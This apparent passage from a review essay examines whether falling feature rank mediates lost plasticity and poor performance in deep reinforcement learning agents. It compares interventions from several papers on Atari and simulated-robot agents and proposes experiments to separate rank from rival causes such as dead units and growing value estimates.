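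changing data → less diverse features → lost plasticity → poor performance

Several groups have tested parts of this chain since 2020, mostly on Atari video games and simulated walking robots.

### Rank as a measure of diversity

For a batch of inputs, the features form a table with one row per input and one column per unit. The table's singular values measure how strongly the features extend in each of several perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of these directions whose singular values add up to at least 99% of the total.

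Ranks from different papers are not directly comparable, because some papers square the singular values before computing the rank. Suppose the singular values are 90, 8 and 2. Without squaring, the first two make up only 98% of the total, so the rank is 3. With squaring, the first alone makes up 99.2% of the total, so the rank is 1.

### The original link

*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) studies value networks, which predict the total reward that will follow an action. These networks usually learn by bootstrapping, in which the training target is the reward just received plus the network's own estimate of later reward. The targets therefore change as the network changes, even if the agent learns offline, from a fixed recording of earlier play.

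They trained DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm, on five Atari games with five runs each. After offline training, often only 20 to 100 of the representation's 512 possible directions were still active, and scores generally fell as this number, the rank, fell.

Their evidence that bootstrapping lowers rank is experimental. When they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the rewards that actually followed, rank did not collapse. On a small simulated grid, rank collapsed even when they restarted the network from random weights before each round of fitting, so the loss of rank can carry over between rounds through the targets alone. Bootstrapping is a narrower cause than "changing data", since the recorded data never changed.

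To test whether rank affects performance, Kumar and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

Penalty = (largest singular value)² − (smallest singular value)²

Offline, the penalty raised DQN's scores in all 16 games tested, with a median gain of 74.5%. It improved CQL, a stronger offline algorithm, in 11 games, with a median gain of 14.1%. When agents collected their own data, the median score rose by 20.6% for Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, but fell by 11.5% for DQN. Kumar and colleagues concede that the penalty "only addresses a symptom" of the problem.

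Adding the penalty usually raised the rank, but the penalty can also shrink without any change in rank. If the largest and smallest singular values are 10 and 1, the penalty is 99. Halving every feature reduces it to about 25 and leaves the rank the same. The penalty therefore favours smaller features too, which might help by keeping value estimates from growing out of control.

The experiment also lacks an arm with the penalty but without bootstrapping, so the gain may be unrelated to the collapse that bootstrapping causes.

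### Rank and performance when other settings vary

In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested what they called the "rank collapse hypothesis". Atari agents with higher rank scored higher when the experiments used one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates. The correlation disappeared when they added other models and a wider range of settings. Some agents with collapsed features had excellent scores, and some with high rank played badly.

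Across 256 configurations on two games, rank correlated strongly with performance in networks that used the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input, but not in networks that used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67 on average but did not improve performance.

A ReLU unit is "dead" when it outputs zero on every input. Dead units add nothing to the rank, so the rank cannot exceed the number of live units. Gulcehre and colleagues believe that dead units cause both the low rank and the poor performance late in training. If so, low rank would be a symptom of the dead units and would not mediate their effect on performance.

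Gulcehre and colleagues also drew a causal graph and estimated the effect of high rank. On the game Gravitar, ReLU agents in the top three quarters by rank outscored those in the bottom quarter by 1.65 on a normalised scale. For tanh agents, the difference was 0.03 ± 0.09. These figures come from sorting finished agents by rank, so the groups could also differ in learning rate or the number of dead units. Gulcehre and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is not necessarily a causal effect, and say that researchers cannot set rank directly because it is continuous.

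Researchers can at least cap the representation's rank by narrowing a layer. Gulcehre and colleagues did this in a simple game called Catch. Very narrow layers reduced performance, but agents could still solve the game with a low rank.

Another of their interventions used CURL to raise the rank. CURL is an extra training objective that makes the network produce similar features for an image and an altered copy of it. A large weight on this objective prevented the collapse but lowered scores. This is weak evidence against the chain, because a strong second objective competes with the main one and could hide a benefit from higher rank.

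### Rival mediators of plasticity

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) measured plasticity directly in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*. Every 5,000 training steps, they copied the network, trained the copy for 2,000 steps on random targets, and recorded the remaining error. They repeated this with ten sets of targets. Their 128 DQN agents played simple games built from image-classification data, and varied in task, images, optimiser and seed.

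Lyle and colleagues compared plasticity with four proposed causes: the rank of the features, the rank of the weights, the size of the weights and the share of inactive units. Each correlated weakly with plasticity, positively in some tasks and negatively in others. They argue that a quantity whose correlation changes sign "can be ruled out as a causal factor".

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose raising the rank by 10 adds 10 points of plasticity. In one task, a higher learning rate raises the rank by 10 but lowers plasticity by 15 points through a separate mechanism. Agents with higher rank would then be 5 points less plastic in that task, even though rank helps. The changing signs make it unlikely that rank alone explains plasticity loss, but rank could still contribute.

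Lyle and colleagues instead emphasise the shape of the loss landscape. They compared ordinary training with a random walk that took steps of the same size from the same starting weights. The landscape became steeper in both cases, but its steepest directions sharpened much faster under training. This control shows that the direction of the steps matters as well as the distance, but not that the steeper landscape causes the loss of plasticity.

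A simpler experiment by the same researchers identified one harmful path. They trained a network to memorise random labels for digit images and reshuffled the labels at intervals. The optimiser, Adam, divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. After a sudden change, the average adapts faster than the estimate. If the gradient suddenly becomes 100 times larger, updates under Adam's default settings grow to more than six times their normal size within ten steps. In the experiment, such updates killed most of the ReLU units, and changing two optimiser settings prevented the damage. Oversized updates could therefore cause dead units, low rank and lost plasticity together.

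Among the remedies Lyle and colleagues tried on the small games, those thought to smooth the loss landscape generally preserved plasticity best. One was layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer. They then added it to a version of DQN on 57 Atari games, with three seeds per game, and performance improved across the benchmark. They acknowledge that they cannot definitively attribute this gain to better plasticity. Like batch normalisation, layer normalisation may smooth the loss landscape but help training for some other reason.

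### A longer chain in PPO

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) extended the chain to PPO in *No Representation, No Trust*. PPO is an algorithm that trains a policy network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate value. It makes several passes, or epochs, over each batch of experience. To prevent drastic changes, it stops pushing an action's probability in a given situation once it has changed by a set proportion. Moalla and colleagues argue that this safeguard, known as a trust region, fails when rank is very low.

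They proved this for a network with only one live feature. For example, suppose the feature is 1 in situation A and 0.5 in situation B, and the good action starts with a probability of 0.5 in both. If the limit is a 20% increase, PPO stops using A to raise the probability once it reaches 0.6 there. But it still uses B, and since both probabilities depend on the same feature, the probability in A keeps rising. When the probability in B reaches 0.6, the one in A is 0.69, an increase of 38%.

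Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five seeds per setting. They tried two activation functions on each robot, for a total of eight robot tasks. The policy's rank declined in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot tasks. More epochs made rank fall sooner, and performance collapsed in three games and on three robots. Because the researchers set the number of epochs, this is experimental evidence that extra epochs can cause both the fall in rank and the collapse in performance, but not that one causes the other.

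In the most extreme collapse, every feature unit was dead and the network gave the same action probabilities in every situation. Such a network cannot play well, so a total loss of rank necessarily leads to poor performance. It is less clear whether smaller losses of rank do harm. Moalla and colleagues say their causal account "primarily holds around the collapse regime".

Their main intervention, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), penalises changes in the last hidden layer's inputs to its activation function:

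PFO penalty = sum of (current value − value before the update)²

PFO raised the rank, reduced the number of dead units, preserved plasticity and brought the policy closer to its trust region. Performance no longer collapsed in Phoenix and NameThisGame, two of the affected games. However, keeping these values close to their old ones also directly limits how far the policy can change, so PFO might prevent collapse even if rank played no part.

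Other interventions fit the chain less neatly. Adjusting Adam raised the rank on Atari but did not prevent collapse on its own. Letting the policy and critic share layers removed the highest ranks in Phoenix and NameThisGame but made very poor results less common. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing layers made both rank and performance collapse. Sharing also became harmful in Phoenix when the researchers hid 90% of the rewards. Good performance therefore seems compatible with a moderately low rank but not with an extremely low one.

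Some evidence also supports an arrow in the opposite direction, from poor performance to lower critic rank. In most environments, the critic's rank fell sharply only after the policy had deteriorated and rewards had become rarer.

Moalla and colleagues note that their networks were relatively small and had no normalisation layers, so the results may not generalise. They also call for more work on what causes features to deteriorate.

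### Growing value estimates

More recent work treats low rank as one of several possible problems. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguished low rank from runaway growth in the critic's value estimates. Their 612 runs covered five simulated robot tasks and mostly used the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm. They chose very wide critics without normalisation because these often fail.

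In seven runs at the highest update rate on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, critics kept learning for 60,000 steps with more than three-quarters of their units dormant, or nearly inactive. Critics could therefore learn despite collapse, though it may still have hurt them. Periodically resetting the critic gave better final results on all six seeds compared, but a reset changes much more than rank. One run that continued to 200,000 steps ended below half its best score, after its value estimates had grown.

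Bu and colleagues stopped a run as failed when the critic's error or value estimates exploded. This happened in 31 of 64 runs on the Walker2d robot and 11 of 32 on the Ant robot. They then tested how well early measurements predicted failure, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Measurement after 15,000 steps | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
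| Fall in rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Dormant units were not a useful predictor of failure, but falling rank predicted it about as well as growing values did, so we cannot tell from these figures which of the two is the cause. The definition of failure also favours value growth as a predictor, because the critic's error tends to increase with its estimates. However, high values did not always coincide with failure. Of the 33 Walker2d runs that did not fail, 18 ended with values at least as high as the lowest value at which another run had failed.

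On Walker2d, none of the 32 runs with layer normalisation in the critic failed, compared with 17 of 32 ordinary runs with the same seeds. Normalisation slowed value growth and kept both rank and the number of active units high, so this result does not separate these explanations either. Among the 15 pairs in which neither run failed, the normalised agents collected about a third as much reward as the ordinary ones. Higher rank therefore did not guarantee better performance, although this comparison leaves out the seeds on which the ordinary critic failed.

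Other recent papers also disagree about the mechanism. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats diverging value estimates as one possible cause of severe plasticity loss, while *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causal mechanisms from theory. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) still presents a simultaneous fall in rank and performance as evidence for the collapse hypothesis. *AltNet* (2025) states that the precise cause of plasticity loss "remains unknown" and uses performance as a proxy for plasticity. This proxy may be practical for comparing remedies, but it rules out testing whether lost plasticity reduces performance.

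### The interventions compared

In the table below, the treatment is what the researchers think causes the collapse: bootstrapping or frequent updates in value networks, and extra epochs in PPO.

| Intervention | Did it move the proposed mediator? | What else did it change? | Did researchers try it with the treatment off? | Explanations that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank penalty (Kumar and colleagues) | Usually raised rank | Favoured smaller features | No | Higher rank or smaller features |
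| Tanh instead of ReLU (Gulcehre and colleagues) | Raised rank | Avoided dead ReLU units and altered learning throughout the network | No | Rank is a by-product, or matters only in some networks |
| Strong CURL objective (Gulcehre and colleagues) | Raised rank | Competed with the main objective | No | Rank does not help, or competition hid its benefit |
| Layer normalisation in DQN (Lyle and colleagues) | Preserved plasticity in small games | Changed the signals and gradients | No | Better plasticity or easier training in general |
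| PFO (Moalla and colleagues) | Raised rank and preserved plasticity | Reduced dead units and limited policy changes | Partly, in runs with fewer epochs | Rank, live units or smaller policy changes |
| Adjusted Adam (Moalla and colleagues) | Raised rank on Atari | Reduced the size of the features | Partly, in runs with fewer epochs | Rank is not the main cause, or did not rise enough |
| Layer normalisation in the critic (Bu and colleagues) | Kept rank high | Slowed value growth and kept units active | No | Rank, live units or slower value growth |

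### Which links have support

The best-supported link is that bootstrapping and extra updates lower rank, because researchers varied both directly and saw rank change. But in three of the four robot tasks that Kumar and colleagues tested online, more updates raised the rank. Rank can also collapse without bootstrapping, as Gulcehre and colleagues saw when a network learned to imitate recorded play at a high learning rate.

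The evidence for the link from rank to plasticity is mainly correlational. PFO improved both, but it also changed several other things that could affect plasticity. The evidence for the link from plasticity to performance is no stronger, because none of these experiments restored plasticity while leaving the other candidate causes unchanged.

Interventions on rank have had mixed effects on performance. The penalty used by Kumar and colleagues helped most offline agents, while tanh and CURL raised rank without improving performance. One possible explanation is that rank matters only below a threshold, like the 30 features in the running example, where it is too low for the network to distinguish the situations it faces.

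An easy next step would be to reanalyse existing data. Moalla and colleagues published their run histories, and their comparison of interventions pools 15 runs per condition, with different numbers of epochs. Separating these runs by epoch count would give a rough four-arm comparison of few and many epochs, with and without the PFO penalty. It would show whether PFO removes the harm done by extra epochs or helps agents regardless of epoch count, but it would not isolate the effect of rank.

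The most informative new experiment would train PPO with many epochs and use a penalty to keep the policy's rank the same as at the matching stage of a run with few epochs. The penalty should act on each singular value's share of the total, which stays the same when all the features shrink by the same factor. Unlike PFO, it should not restrict changes to the policy. Researchers would measure plasticity, dead units and feature size in every run, and would also add the penalty to runs with few epochs to check for side effects.

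If plasticity and performance survived while the features grew as large as before, the case for rank as a mediator would be much stronger. If performance collapsed with rank intact, the main cause would have to be something else. Dead units would be hard to rule out completely as the cause, because a rank of 50 requires at least 50 live units. But the other 462 units in a 512-unit layer could still die, so the experiment could separate most of the damage to units from the loss of rank. Because only some runs collapse, the researchers should choose a game and epoch count at which nearly every ordinary run fails, or use many more than five seeds.
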